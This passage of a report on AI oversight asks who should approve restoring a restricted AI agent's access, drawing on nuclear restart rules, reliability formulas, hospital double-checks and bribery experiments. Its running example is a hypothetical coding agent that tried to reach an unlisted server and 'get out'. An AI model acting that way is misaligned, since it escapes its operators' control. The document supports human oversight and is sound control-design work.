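### What the NRC asked other plants to do

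On 8 July 1983, the NRC sent the operators of every US reactor *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, usually known as Generic Letter 83-28. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.) One of the letter's aims was to ensure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart".

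Despite its title, the letter was formally a request for information. Plant operators had 120 days to report under oath how far they already complied and what they planned to change. An operator that did not intend to adopt a measure had to give a safety justification. NRC staff then combined the best features of the replies into guidelines for judging each plant's procedures. Under the guidelines, a review team should establish four things before anyone authorises a restart:

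- what caused the trip, and in what order events happened;
- that the plant has corrected the cause, at least for the near term;
- that the major safety systems responded within their specified limits;
- that the review has uncovered no new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected.

If the team can't establish all four, the plant's operations review committee, or a group with similar authority and experience, must assess the event independently. The plant must also preserve the physical evidence the reviewers would need.

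The third criterion addresses Salem's mistake, because anyone who had to confirm that the breakers opened on the automatic signal would have needed to look at the printout. A second signature alone might not have helped, because both signers could have assumed that the breakers had worked.

The guidelines also recommend that the team's leader be at least a shift supervisor and hold, or have held, a senior operator's licence for that plant. The second member should be a shift technical advisor or an engineer trained to analyse how the plant behaves during disturbances. A shift supervisor is not very senior, so the NRC was relying more on knowledge of the plant than on rank.

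Both members must agree to the restart. If either objects, the plant stays shut until the committee has reviewed the trip. One person can therefore stop a hasty restart but can't keep the plant shut indefinitely. The software company could give the same power to the engineer who cut the coding agent's access, so that her objection would send the request to the head of security.

The guidelines don't prevent a supervisor who ordered a trip from leading its review. The second reviewer provides some separation, but both reviewers work for a plant that loses money while it is shut. Salem's procedure, which the NRC accepted, gave the final decision to the operations manager, whose job is to run the plant. A separate department reviewed every trip, and the station's review committee examined the results if the cause was uncertain or the performance of certain systems was in question.

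San Onofre, a plant in California, set a broader test for calling in independent reviewers. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the reviewers would assess any trip whose cause was unknown or whose significant aspects the staff did not understand well. This test would suit AI better than Salem's, because a company may know exactly which network setting let an agent out and still not understand why the agent tried to leave.

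### When the regulator decides

Together with the regulator's own powers, these guidelines form a ladder:

| What happened | Who must act before the restart |
|---|---|
| Staff understand the trip, and the safety systems worked | The review team's two members agree; at Salem, the operations manager then decides |
| The cause is unclear, a safety system's response is in doubt, or a reviewer objects | The plant's review committee assesses the event |
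| The reactor exceeded a safety limit | The NRC authorises the restart |
| The NRC has placed the plant under special oversight | The NRC checks the repairs and, where it has required its own approval, decides |

Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36, a safety limit is a bound on an important quantity, such as the pressure in the cooling system, that protects the physical barriers holding in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. The operator may not resume operation until the NRC authorises it.

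Because the limit is in writing, nobody has to argue after an incident about whether it was serious enough to involve the regulator. However, the ladder sets only a minimum. The commissioners decided on Salem's restart even though a breaker that fails to open doesn't in itself exceed a safety limit.

The regulator can also watch restarts that it doesn't have to approve. Before a plant restarts after an event, NRC inspectors evaluate whether it has resolved the issues, for example by attending meetings of its review committee. An AI developer could similarly let an outside evaluator observe its restart decisions. The evaluator would have no veto but would at least know who had approved what.

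The NRC has a special oversight process, set out in its Manual Chapter 0350, for plants with serious problems. NRC staff identify what the operator must do before restarting, verify that it has fixed the problems, and set criteria for returning the plant to normal oversight. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, went through this process after workers found during a 2002 refuelling shutdown that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the pressure. The NRC required its own approval for the restart and gave it in March 2004.

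The NRC lifted the restrictions on Davis-Besse in two decisions, first allowing the restart and later ending the special oversight. An AI company could likewise restore an agent's permissions first and decide separately when to end the closer monitoring.

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. Under Condition 31, it can direct an operator to shut down a plant or process, and the operator may not then restart it without the regulator's consent. Under Condition 30, the regulator can also require its consent for a restart after a planned shutdown for maintenance and inspection.

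Condition 31 therefore lets the same body impose a restriction and lift it, as the Federal Reserve did with its cap on Wells Fargo.

### The Department of Energy approves its own restarts

Contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories and weapons plants. Where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not license the work, the department writes the restart rules and decides who approves each restart, and it also needs the facilities' output. In this respect it resembles an AI developer more than a power company does.

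The Department of Energy's *Startup and Restart of Nuclear Facilities* (1995), known as Order 425.1, required that if a department official had ordered a shutdown for safety reasons, the restart be approved by someone "of a level commensurate with the official ordering the shutdown". The Secretarial Officer, who heads one of the department's main programmes, could require approval from someone more senior.

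This seniority threshold stops a junior official from undoing a senior official's order. But like any such threshold, it sets only a minimum rank, so the official who ordered a shutdown could also approve the restart.

The rule also makes the approver's level depend on who acted first. If a junior official and a programme head could both have shut a facility for the same fault, approval to restart would normally have been easier to get after the junior official's order. When a contractor shut a facility itself, local procedures could let it approve the restart, except where there were serious safety reasons. This may have the benefit of encouraging contractors to stop early, but it also gives them a reason to stop just before the department orders them to.

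An AI company couldn't copy the rule for an automated monitor, since software has no rank. The company would have to choose the approver's level on some other basis, such as how much harm the agent could do.

The department did use potential harm to decide who could approve a restart after an extended shutdown. It sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, based broadly on whether an accident could have significant effects outside the site (Category 1), significant effects elsewhere on the site (Category 2), or mainly local effects (Category 3). In 1995, the Secretarial Officer had to personally approve restarting a Category 1 facility that had been shut down for six months, but could delegate the decision for a Category 2 facility after an extended shutdown.

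Restarting after a long shutdown can require a senior approver even if nothing dangerous caused the shutdown, because the facility may have changed in the meantime. Operators forget procedures, experienced staff leave, and equipment deteriorates. An AI agent's surroundings can change much faster. After a three-month pause, the coding agent might return to a codebase with new tools and new secrets, which its earlier approval wouldn't cover.

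A facility's safety basis is the approved analysis of its hazards and of the controls needed to contain them. If a facility had operated outside its safety basis, the order also required the restart to be approved at the same level as the original safety basis. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010) applied a similar rule to violations of a safety limit.

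This would work better for the coding agent, because it doesn't depend on who or what raised the alarm. If the head of engineering approved the list of servers the agent could reach, and the agent tried to reach one that wasn't on it, someone at her level would have to approve the agent's return to service. She might do this herself, and she would know why the company set that limit. But she would also have her original decision to defend, so the company would still need someone independent to examine the evidence.

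### Separation through the readiness review

In the department's system, that separation comes from the readiness review, a structured check that equipment, people and procedures are fit to operate. Under the 1995 order, managers were not meant to use these reviews to confirm that their own facilities were ready. The contractor had to finish its preparations, carry out its own review and certify that the facility was ready before the department's team did a second review.

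The team's leader and other senior members couldn't come from an office that directly managed the work unless the official approving the restart allowed an exception. No member was supposed to review work they were directly responsible for. The same official could order a shutdown and approve the restart, but other people would normally have examined the facility in between.

The reviewers could also block a restart by recording a prestart finding, a problem that the contractor had to fix before the approver could authorise the restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power. A developer could give its advisers this power without letting them run the company, because each finding concerns one problem and lapses once that problem is fixed.

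The approver chose the organisation that would verify the fixes, so an approver in a hurry could choose a lenient one.

The Department of Energy strengthened the reviews in 2010. The team leader had to document that members had no conflicts of interest, and members could record dissenting opinions. The report also had to contain enough detail that a knowledgeable reader would be expected to reach the same conclusion. An AI company could test a report against this standard with little effort by giving an engineer from another team the evidence without the conclusion and asking whether she would restore the agent's access.

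The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), Order 425.1E, kept the rule on commensurate rank and also barred every member of a review team from assessing facilities they were directly responsible for. After a safety shutdown ordered by the department, the contractor and the department had to conduct their reviews one after the other, so the second team could check the first team's work.

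### The August 2026 order

On 5 August 2026, the Department of Energy replaced that order with Order 425.1F, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), which no longer covers Category 3 facilities. Its Attachment 3 sets out who approves each kind of restart, without the earlier wording about commensurate rank. The table compares the four versions for Category 1 facilities; the 2026 column applies to those on the department's own sites.

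| | 1995 | 2010 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver after a department official orders a safety shutdown | Official of commensurate level, or higher if designated | Same | Same | Safety basis approval authority or designee |
| Approver after an extended shutdown | Secretarial Officer | Secretarial Officer | Secretarial Officer | Senior contractor official |
| Length of an extended shutdown | 6 months | 6 months, adjustable to 12 | 12 months, adjustable to 18 | 24 months |
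| Department reviewers with direct responsibility for the facility | Senior members excluded, with exceptions; others should not review their own work | Similar, with conflicts of interest documented | Excluded | Leader excluded; others excluded "to the maximum extent possible" |

The safety basis approval authority is the department official who approves a facility's safety analysis. For facilities elsewhere, the head of the responsible programme, or a designee, approves the same restarts. Naming a fixed office is an improvement in one respect, because who approves the restart no longer depends on who ordered the shutdown. An AI company could use a similar rule even when a monitor had imposed the restriction.

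However, the new rule doesn't guarantee seniority or separation of duties. If the Secretary of Energy orders a shutdown, the table allows a much less senior official to approve the restart. If the approval authority orders the shutdown, that official can also lift it. The same official approves the plan for the department's review and authorises its start. One office may therefore accept the original safety analysis, decide what the reviewers will examine, and approve the restart.

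The department also reduced the number of reviews. Under the 2024 order, contractor and department teams normally both reviewed a restart. Now only one does, and the approver's level determines which. After a shutdown of more than two years, a senior contractor official approves the restart, so the contractor carries out the review. The contractor's reviewers may not assess facilities they are directly responsible for, a stricter rule than the one for the department's own reviewers, but they still work for the organisation that wants to restart.

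Some of this is defensible. A contractor usually knows its facility better than the department does, and two full reviews may be excessive when a facility has merely been idle. The department also kept the decision when one of its officials had ordered the shutdown for safety reasons. But a facility that has been idle for two years may have lost much of its experienced staff, and an outsider is more likely to question whether those who remain are ready.

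The Department of Energy's earlier *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), which covered only facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy, had almost the same approval table. Accidents are rare, and neither version has been in force long enough to show whether the lighter rules lead to more of them.

### Two keys for one order

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons addresses a different danger by making it much harder for one disturbed, bribed or disloyal person to act alone. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together.

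Launch officers check that a launch order is genuine, and they aren't supposed to judge whether it is wise. The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, so the two-person rule covers only the carrying out of a decision that one person may have made.

Requiring two people to turn keys would probably not have prevented the mistake at Salem on 22 February. The people who restarted the reactor were allowed to do so and believed it was safe.

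The software company needs protection from both unauthorised restarts and mistaken approvals. Requiring two engineers to enter the command that restores the coding agent's access would stop one engineer from restoring it secretly, or a thief from restoring it with one stolen password. It would do little about a mistaken approval from the head of engineering, because both engineers would be following a genuine order. To catch that mistake, someone has to examine the evidence and be free to refuse.

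### Where reactors and AI systems differ

The restart ladder works partly because engineers understand reactors well. At Salem, they could find the worn latch, measure the force on it and replace it. An AI developer can fix the network setting that let a model out, but it usually can't find and replace whatever made the model try to get out. Under the NRC's guidelines, a case goes to a review committee if its cause is unexplained. If an AI company applied the same test to its models' behaviour, most serious incidents would probably go to the committee, so the company would need a committee that could meet at short notice.

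Reviewing every restart in depth would take too long. The Department of Energy normally allows three weeks for its part of a readiness review: one to read documents, one on site and one to write the report. The contractor should also give 90 days' notice. Such a delay might be acceptable for a large training run after an escape, but not for a coding agent that tripped a faulty alarm overnight. The department exempts routine restarts after short interruptions from these reviews if staff follow approved procedures, but not restarts after a safety shutdown that one of its officials ordered. An AI company could similarly exempt restarts after alarms that someone outside the product team has confirmed were false.

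Reactors also have written safety limits based on measurable quantities such as pressure and temperature. No one has an equivalent number for how likely a model is to escape. A company can still list events that always send the decision to someone more senior, such as a connection to an unlisted server or any access to customer data. These triggers are cruder than a pressure limit, but the company can set them before an incident, when nobody is waiting for a particular agent to be restarted.

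The regulator is harder to replace, because the NRC can keep a power plant shut against its owner's wishes and no AI developer in the earlier examples faced a body with that power over its restarts. The Department of Energy, which sets the rules for its own restarts, had required independent reviewers and senior approval for decades, then relaxed several of those requirements with a single order. An AI developer could do the same within hours, even while one of its models was under restriction. It could reduce that risk by committing in advance to apply any looser rule only to restrictions imposed after the change.

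## Does a second approver reduce error and abuse?

Banks and nuclear regulators have required second approvers for decades, but that doesn't show the control works. A second approver could help the software company by catching an honest mistake in the first approver's reading of the logs, making it harder to restore the coding agent's access for a bad reason, or judging the case without an earlier decision to defend. The evidence is uneven, and some of it suggests a badly arranged second approval does harm.

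No published experiment seems to have compared one approver with two for lifting restrictions on an AI system. The closest evidence comes from power plants, hospitals, banks and laboratory games about bribery.

### Two checkers are rarely independent

Suppose each of two approvers would miss a particular fault 10% of the time. If the second is no more likely to miss it when the first has missed it, both will miss it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, call such independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

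Their handbook helps engineers estimate how often plant staff make mistakes, and it sorts dependence into five levels. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the formula for each level. If *N* is the second person's ordinary chance of missing a fault, the chance that she misses one the first person has already missed is:

- zero dependence: *N*
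- low dependence: (1 + 19*N*) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6*N*) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + *N*) / 2
- complete dependence: 1

Multiplying this by the first person's miss rate gives the chance that both miss the fault.

| Dependence | Second misses what the first missed (*N* = 10%) | Both miss it (*N* = 10%) | Both miss it (*N* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
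| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Under high dependence, the second approver misses at least half of the mistakes the first one missed, however skilled she is. Choosing more careful people reduces the total number of mistakes, but it doesn't bring that share below half.

Rather than add a third approver, the software company would do better to find a second who is less like the first. For longer chains, the handbook makes the simplifying assumption that each person's result depends only on the person immediately before. On that assumption, three highly dependent approvers would all miss the fault 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55), more often than two moderately dependent ones would.

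Requiring two approvals also blocks more safe restarts. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of safe requests and their mistakes are independent, at least one will refuse 19% of safe requests (1 − 0.9²). The company should take these wrongful refusals into account, especially for an agent whose alarms are usually false.

These formulas are more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Swain and Guttmann openly relied on judgement for many of their numbers because they had few measurements. Yang and Park report that the weights in the dependence formulas (1/20, 1/7 and 1/2) have no documented basis. They add that engineers have used the weights unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data became available.

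Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from students who started up a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weight ranged from about 20% to 100%, but each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials. Every pair in their table had at least one trial in which both actions failed, so typical dependence may be weaker. The same student performed both actions in a pair, whereas an approval rule involves two people.

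### Why approvers miss the same fault

Two approvers who rely on the same data can easily make the same mistake. In Swain and Guttmann's example, a tax preparer who does the sums perfectly can still file a wrong return if the customer brings a false but believable record of expenses. If both of the coding agent's approvers read only the product team's summary of the logs, neither can notice what the summary omits. The company could have the second approver take the connection records directly from the firewall.

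According to the handbook, dependence also tends to be higher between people with similar status, training and responsibilities, and between tasks done close together in time. Two engineers who report to the same manager and discuss the restart in the same 06:00 meeting are therefore a poor choice. The manager's wish to have the agent back could affect both of them, and they may have learned to look for the same kinds of fault.

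Choosing people who do different kinds of work is a plausible remedy, but it may not always help. In Yang and Park's preliminary analysis, dependence between two actions was lower when they involved different parts of the control display, but higher when they involved different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that the actions involving different kinds of thinking may have been successive stages of one task, such as a diagnosis and the response to it. A second approver who only decides how to respond to the first approver's diagnosis has not checked that diagnosis.

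Knowing the first checker's answer can also influence the second checker. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, which are closer to joint confirmation. For example, a check is primed if the second nurse hears "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" before working out the dose herself.

A newer NRC model, presented in 2021, covers how one person's failure changes the context for later actions. A mistaken first approval could do this at the software company, because the second approver sees a request that a colleague has already signed, and the product team may already be preparing the restart. She could record her own answer before seeing the first approver's, which would take almost no extra effort.

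A supervisor might not examine the work at all. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator fails to carry out a single spoken instruction to restore a valve about 0.1% of the time. They also estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor will then wrongly believe the valve is back in position, because supervisors seldom check. The error would therefore go uncorrected 0.09% of the time, which is so close to 0.1% that their handbook does not lower its estimate to account for the supervisor. A head of engineering who signs because she assumes her staff have read the logs would add similarly little protection.

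A later check can still limit the damage. In one of the handbook's examples, a technician has a 1% chance of forgetting to reconnect a backup generator after its weekly test, and an inspector has a 10% chance of missing the mistake. The generator is then unavailable 0.1% of the time because of human error. Another check four days later, with a 5% chance of missing the fault, reduces this to about 0.06%. The company could have someone review the coding agent's access the day after restoring it, which would shorten the time the agent keeps that access after a mistaken approval.

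### Hospitals often require checks that staff don't complete

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs, and the evidence on whether the second nurse catches honest errors is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and associated double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omission. The study did not assign the checks at random in that comparison, so better staffing or more careful nurses could account for some of the difference.

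The same study cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define independent checking or investigate how well nurses followed it. The review therefore can't show whether independent checks fail or nurses seldom perform them.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian neonatal units, compared units that reported lower and higher error rates. In 43% of the units, a second physician checked prescriptions for high-risk drugs only, and this share did not differ significantly between the two groups. Checking every prescription was more common in the units with lower reported error rates (25% against 15%). This is weak evidence for checking every prescription, because the survey relied on the units' own reports, and a unit that looks harder for errors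 may report more of them.

In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff had to find errors and avoid hazards while giving an opioid. They dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight errors and hazards, but completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Only 48% of participants checked the dose, which was the most common step. A hospital could therefore require double-checking and get almost none of its benefit.

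*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports that nurses skip these checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded workplaces or the lack of a second nurse, or because they think the check is unnecessary. An AI company that requires two approvals will probably face the same problem if only one qualified engineer is awake at 06:00. It should either pay for a second approver to be on call or accept that the agent will stay restricted until one is available.

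How people fill in a checklist may matter too. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an inspector misses a wrong setting 1% of the time if she ticks each item as she looks at it, but 10% of the time if she looks at several and then ticks them all. They also assume that inspectors use such lists incorrectly half the time, which some of the handbook's reviewers thought was too optimistic. For the coding agent, the approver could have to copy the address the agent tried to reach into a form, which is harder to do without reading the logs than ticking a box marked "logs reviewed".

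The hospital evidence applies best to the mechanical parts of lifting a restriction. A second engineer can compare the list of permitted servers with the approved list, much as a nurse compares a drug with a prescription. But approvers have no correct answer to compare with when they judge whether the agent is likely to misbehave again. They may also share a mistaken idea of how the agent works.

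### Two officials can be easier to bribe than one

If two approvers decide separately, the second may also deter abuse, since anyone who wants a restriction lifted improperly has to persuade both. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested what happens when they decide together.

The experiment had 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each round, a client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the payment or accept it and then choose whether to do the client a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the client 16, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity. The client could not force an official who accepted the payment to do the favour.

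In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed after two attempts, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the computer chose the honest option, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each independently agreed at the one-official rate, about 6% would have succeeded (0.25 × 0.25). The full-bribe comparison involved 24 groups with one official and 16 with two, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the second official clearly did not produce the expected drop.

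Schickora attributes the difference to pairs being better at seeing where their long-term profit lay. An official acting alone may be tempted to take the bribe and do nothing, which makes the client less likely to pay again. Two officials can persuade each other to do what the client paid for, and their messages suggested that the prospect of profit crowded out concern for others. The difference appeared mainly with larger bribes, and with small ones pairs were, if anything, slightly less likely to deliver.

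Several features of the game made collusion easy. Both officials gained from the deal, they could talk privately, and they dealt with the same client for ten rounds. No outsider could catch or punish them. Two product managers whose bonuses depend on the coding agent would be in a similar position if they had to approve its return together, although their incentive would be the bonus rather than a bribe. The company can change these conditions by choosing an approver who gains nothing, varying the pairs and keeping a record of their discussion. The experiment did not test whether these changes would be enough to prevent collusion.

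Other experimenters required two people on the side paying the bribe to agree. They found no effect when participants played once, but smaller bribes when they played repeatedly. Requiring a second person therefore doesn't always increase corruption, and its effect can depend on which side has to agree and whether the participants deal with each other repeatedly.

An outside observer may deter abuse better than a partner in the decision. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a "Monitor" who might report it was present, because participants expected the Monitor to expose them. This experiment and Schickora's used different games, so they don't directly compare the two roles. Still, they give the software company a reason to let its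 second approver report a suspicious request to someone outside the product team.

Colleagues may trust approvers less for checking carefully. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could cheat for money when reporting their performance, and a leader could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, leaders gained these benefits when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at their own expense. An approver who shares in the gains from a restart may therefore be under the most pressure not to look closely. The company also shouldn't ask the product team to rate the approvers, since the team may favor those who check less.

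### The prospect of a successor

A bank can also bring in a second person later by handing a loan to a new officer. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examines a multinational bank in Argentina that normally moved each borrower to another loan officer after about three years. The data cover 1,248 companies and 100 loan officers between 1997 and 2004. The officers recommended how much to lend and rated each company's risk, so a poor rating could reflect badly on their own lending.

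The ratings became more optimistic and less informative during the first two years of a relationship. After allowing for other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 on the five-point scale at the end of the second year were no more likely to default than those rated 1, the safest rating. At the end of the third year, when a change of officer was imminent, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points.

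The expected handover seems to have caused the change. The same pattern appeared for borrowers who stayed with their officer after all, but not in ratings that a computer produced without the officer's judgement. Officers also had a reason to report problems before they left. Downgrading a company in the third year reduced the number of companies an officer managed by 15%, but the damage to her career was two to four times as large if her successor exposed the problem. The successor's career did not suffer if she reported the problem within six months of taking over.

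This is the strongest evidence here that a new person can weaken the influence of an earlier decision. An engineer who has restored part of the coding agent's access might be more willing to record its odd behaviour if she knows a colleague will take over next Monday. But the study is mainly about concealment. According to Hertzberg and colleagues, officers hid bad news to protect their reputations, and the oldest quarter of them, whose reputations were presumably more settled, did not change their reporting before a handover. An engineer who believes in her earlier decision has nothing to hide, so the threat of exposure may not change her mind. A new approver might still judge the case differently, but the bank's data can't separate that effect from officers' concern for their careers.

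Changing the decision-maker can also make people less careful. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, examined crop loans at an Indian public-sector bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. Each loan was due in full after 12 months, with no payments before then, so a loan made late in an officer's term would fall due under her successor. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and those made in the last month were 22% more likely.

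The farmers had no financial reports, so the officers relied on impressions that managers could not verify. If a loan failed, managers couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected the loan. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both officers had less reason to make an effort. But the prospect of a successor made officers more careful about borrowers who had defaulted before, because the bank had a record of the default that the successor could find. Officers nearing the end of their terms were less likely to lend to these borrowers.

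Two approvers who sign the same form may also rely on each other. Suppose sharing the blame makes each of them miss 30% of faults instead of 10%. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a fault 9% of the time, which is hardly better than the 10% for one careful approver. If their mistakes are moderately dependent, the handbook's formula gives 12%, which is worse than one careful approver.

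The company could reduce this problem by having each approver write down which evidence she examined and why it convinced her. It could also give them different questions, for example asking one whether engineers have fixed the cause and the other whether the monitor can still cut the agent's access. That would make blame easier to assign, but only one person would check each question. For the most important question, both approvers should examine the evidence and answer separately.

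Someone who approves an AI system's restart may have less reason than a loan officer to fear that a successor will find her mistake, because a dangerous agent can behave well for months. The company could give her more reason by having her successor repeat the tests she relied on, using the original logs.

A newcomer may also be too strict. At another lender, clients of loan officers who had been fired became much less likely to get a new loan and faced much higher interest rates. Economists who studied the lender suggested that a replacement has an incentive to cut the bank's exposure and report bad loans, though the fired officers may also have left worse loans behind. A new approver for the coding agent has similar incentives, because people will blame her for a leak after she restores its access, but probably not for the repairs it fails to make while it is offline.

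## How senior should the approver be?

An independent approver can still be too senior or too junior. The software company could ask an engineer from an unrelated project, the head of security or a board committee to approve the coding agent's return, and none of them might care about the product team's targets. If the board had to review every request, its members would soon stop reading them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping a systemic risk when people must authorise agent actions they did not initiate. Sending every request to whoever was on shift could let a junior engineer take a $50 million risk without the authority to do so.

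No published standard seems to set how senior someone must be to lift restrictions on an AI system. Precedents in banking, nuclear safety and defence suggest a workable procedure in which the size of the possible loss sets the starting level of seniority, warning signs raise it by one level, and the approver is normally at least as senior as whoever imposed the restriction.

### Start from the worst credible loss

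A bank can tie a lending officer's authority to the size of the loan. For an AI system, a reasonable substitute for loan size is the worst credible loss, meaning the largest loss that someone who knows the system could seriously argue is possible if lifting the restriction is a mistake.

When deciding how senior the approver should be, the company should count only the loss that lifting the restrictions adds. If an alarm proves false, the agent goes back to work under risks that somebody accepted when approving it, so lifting the restrictions adds almost nothing. If the alarm revealed unexpected behaviour, whoever approved the agent misunderstood how it behaves, and the company should count the full loss again.

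The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering US defence systems, requires more senior approval for greater risks from hazards that engineers cannot eliminate. A designated official must accept each risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. A programme manager may accept a medium or low risk, and an official at programme executive officer level may accept a serious one. Only the acquisition executive, who heads procurement for a whole service or agency, may accept a high risk.

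The department's ratings combine the severity of an accident with its likelihood. An AI company should probably choose the approver by severity alone, because the approver's main job is to judge how likely the agent is to misbehave again. Otherwise the product team could get a junior approver by supplying a low estimate of likelihood, and that junior approver would then have to check it. Ignoring likelihood will send some routine requests to senior people because they carry a remote risk of disaster, which is acceptable if it doesn't happen often.

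People can still argue about which losses are credible, so the safety team should estimate the loss for each permission in advance, when no particular agent is waiting to return to service. It should also note whether the company could undo the damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, would use much the same two properties to decide what an agent may do. It would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, but adjust permissions to the risk in areas such as healthcare.

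### Move up when there are warning signs

When the cause of an incident is unknown, the approver should be one level more senior. If nobody knows why the coding agent tried to reach the server, they can't tell what a repair would have to fix, and any estimate of the loss is partly a guess.

A recurring trigger should do the same. It suggests that the last repair failed or that the last approval was a mistake, and the person who gave that approval now has a reason to defend it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a similar rule for an agent's own repairs. A circuit breaker hands the incident to a human if the agent repeatedly fails to fix the same object, keeps running into policy refusals, or makes a change that doesn't improve the signal it was responding to.

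The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to require a more senior approver. The company can use version history to undo a bad code change, but it can't undo a leak.

Someone else should also make the decision if the approver's own unit would gain from lifting the restriction. A more senior approver may have the same conflict. The head of engineering, for example, outranks the product team's manager but is also responsible for that team's results. The company has to give the decision to someone who doesn't gain, even if that person is no more senior. In a firm with one product, that might be an independent board member or an outside body.

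If these conditions are added into a score, one serious problem may not be enough to send a decision to a more senior approver. Suppose each condition counts for 0.3, and a decision moves up once the total reaches 0.5. If the cause is unknown but no other condition applies, the total is only 0.3, so the decision stays where it is.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested this kind of scoring on 174 constructed cases involving coding agents. With the example weights and threshold, a rule that added up risk signals allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that it should have sent for review. Zabolotnii shows that, under some simple assumptions, the threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight for a score to give the same answers as a rule that blocks an action after any single failure. In the example above, that means a threshold of 0.3 or less, which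 makes adding up the weights unnecessary.

Any one of the four conditions should therefore raise the required seniority by one level. Two or three of them need not raise it further, because they overlap. For example, a fault often recurs because nobody found its cause. This rule is a compromise, and an approver who feels unqualified to decide should always be free to refer the case to someone more senior.

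The rule also depends on somebody noticing the condition. Another company's model wrote a further 124 cases without seeing the rules. In those cases, Zabolotnii's stricter rule still allowed 35 of the 79 actions it should have blocked, because no detector covered them. If the night shift doesn't know that last month's shift had the same alarm, the company will treat a recurring fault as a new one.

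### Don't go below the level that imposed the restriction

If the head of safety restricts an agent, a shift lead should not be able to lift the restriction. The head of safety may have acted on something that isn't in the logs, and the product team could otherwise wait until she had gone home and ask the shift lead.

The Federal Reserve's board voted unanimously to cap Wells Fargo's growth, but in March 2018 its chairman, Jerome Powell, told senators that staff would decide when to lift the cap, "in serious consultation" with board members. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that decisions like this belonged to the governors, whom the Senate confirms, and in May Powell agreed to a board vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo will need a formal vote from the Federal Reserve* (2018).

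A vote by named governors makes clear whom to blame if the decision is wrong, but it may also make them slower to decide. One analyst expected Powell's concession to keep the cap in place into the second half of 2019, partly because it made the decision more political. The cap lasted until 2025, though the bank's slow progress alone could explain that.

As with the nuclear restart rules, setting a minimum rank for the approver doesn't prevent the same person from imposing a restriction and lifting it. *DOE-STD-3006-2000* (2000), a Department of Energy standard on readiness reviews, even names the "Shutdown Official" as the restart authority after an unplanned shutdown that management ordered. The software company therefore needs to require that the approver be at least as senior as the person who imposed the restriction, and be someone else. If the chief executive imposed it, nobody else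 in management qualifies, so the decision goes to the board.

The minimum seniority for the approver is meaningless when a monitor or a junior engineer imposed the restriction. In that case, the approver's seniority should depend only on the loss and the warning signs.

The minimum seniority can also be too high. If the chief executive happens to be awake at 02:00 and cuts an agent's access over a trivial alarm, the board shouldn't have to meet to restore it. She could avoid this by writing down, when she imposes the restriction, that the ordinary approval level applies. She should not be able to add that note later, after the product team has started to complain.

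### The coding agent on four levels

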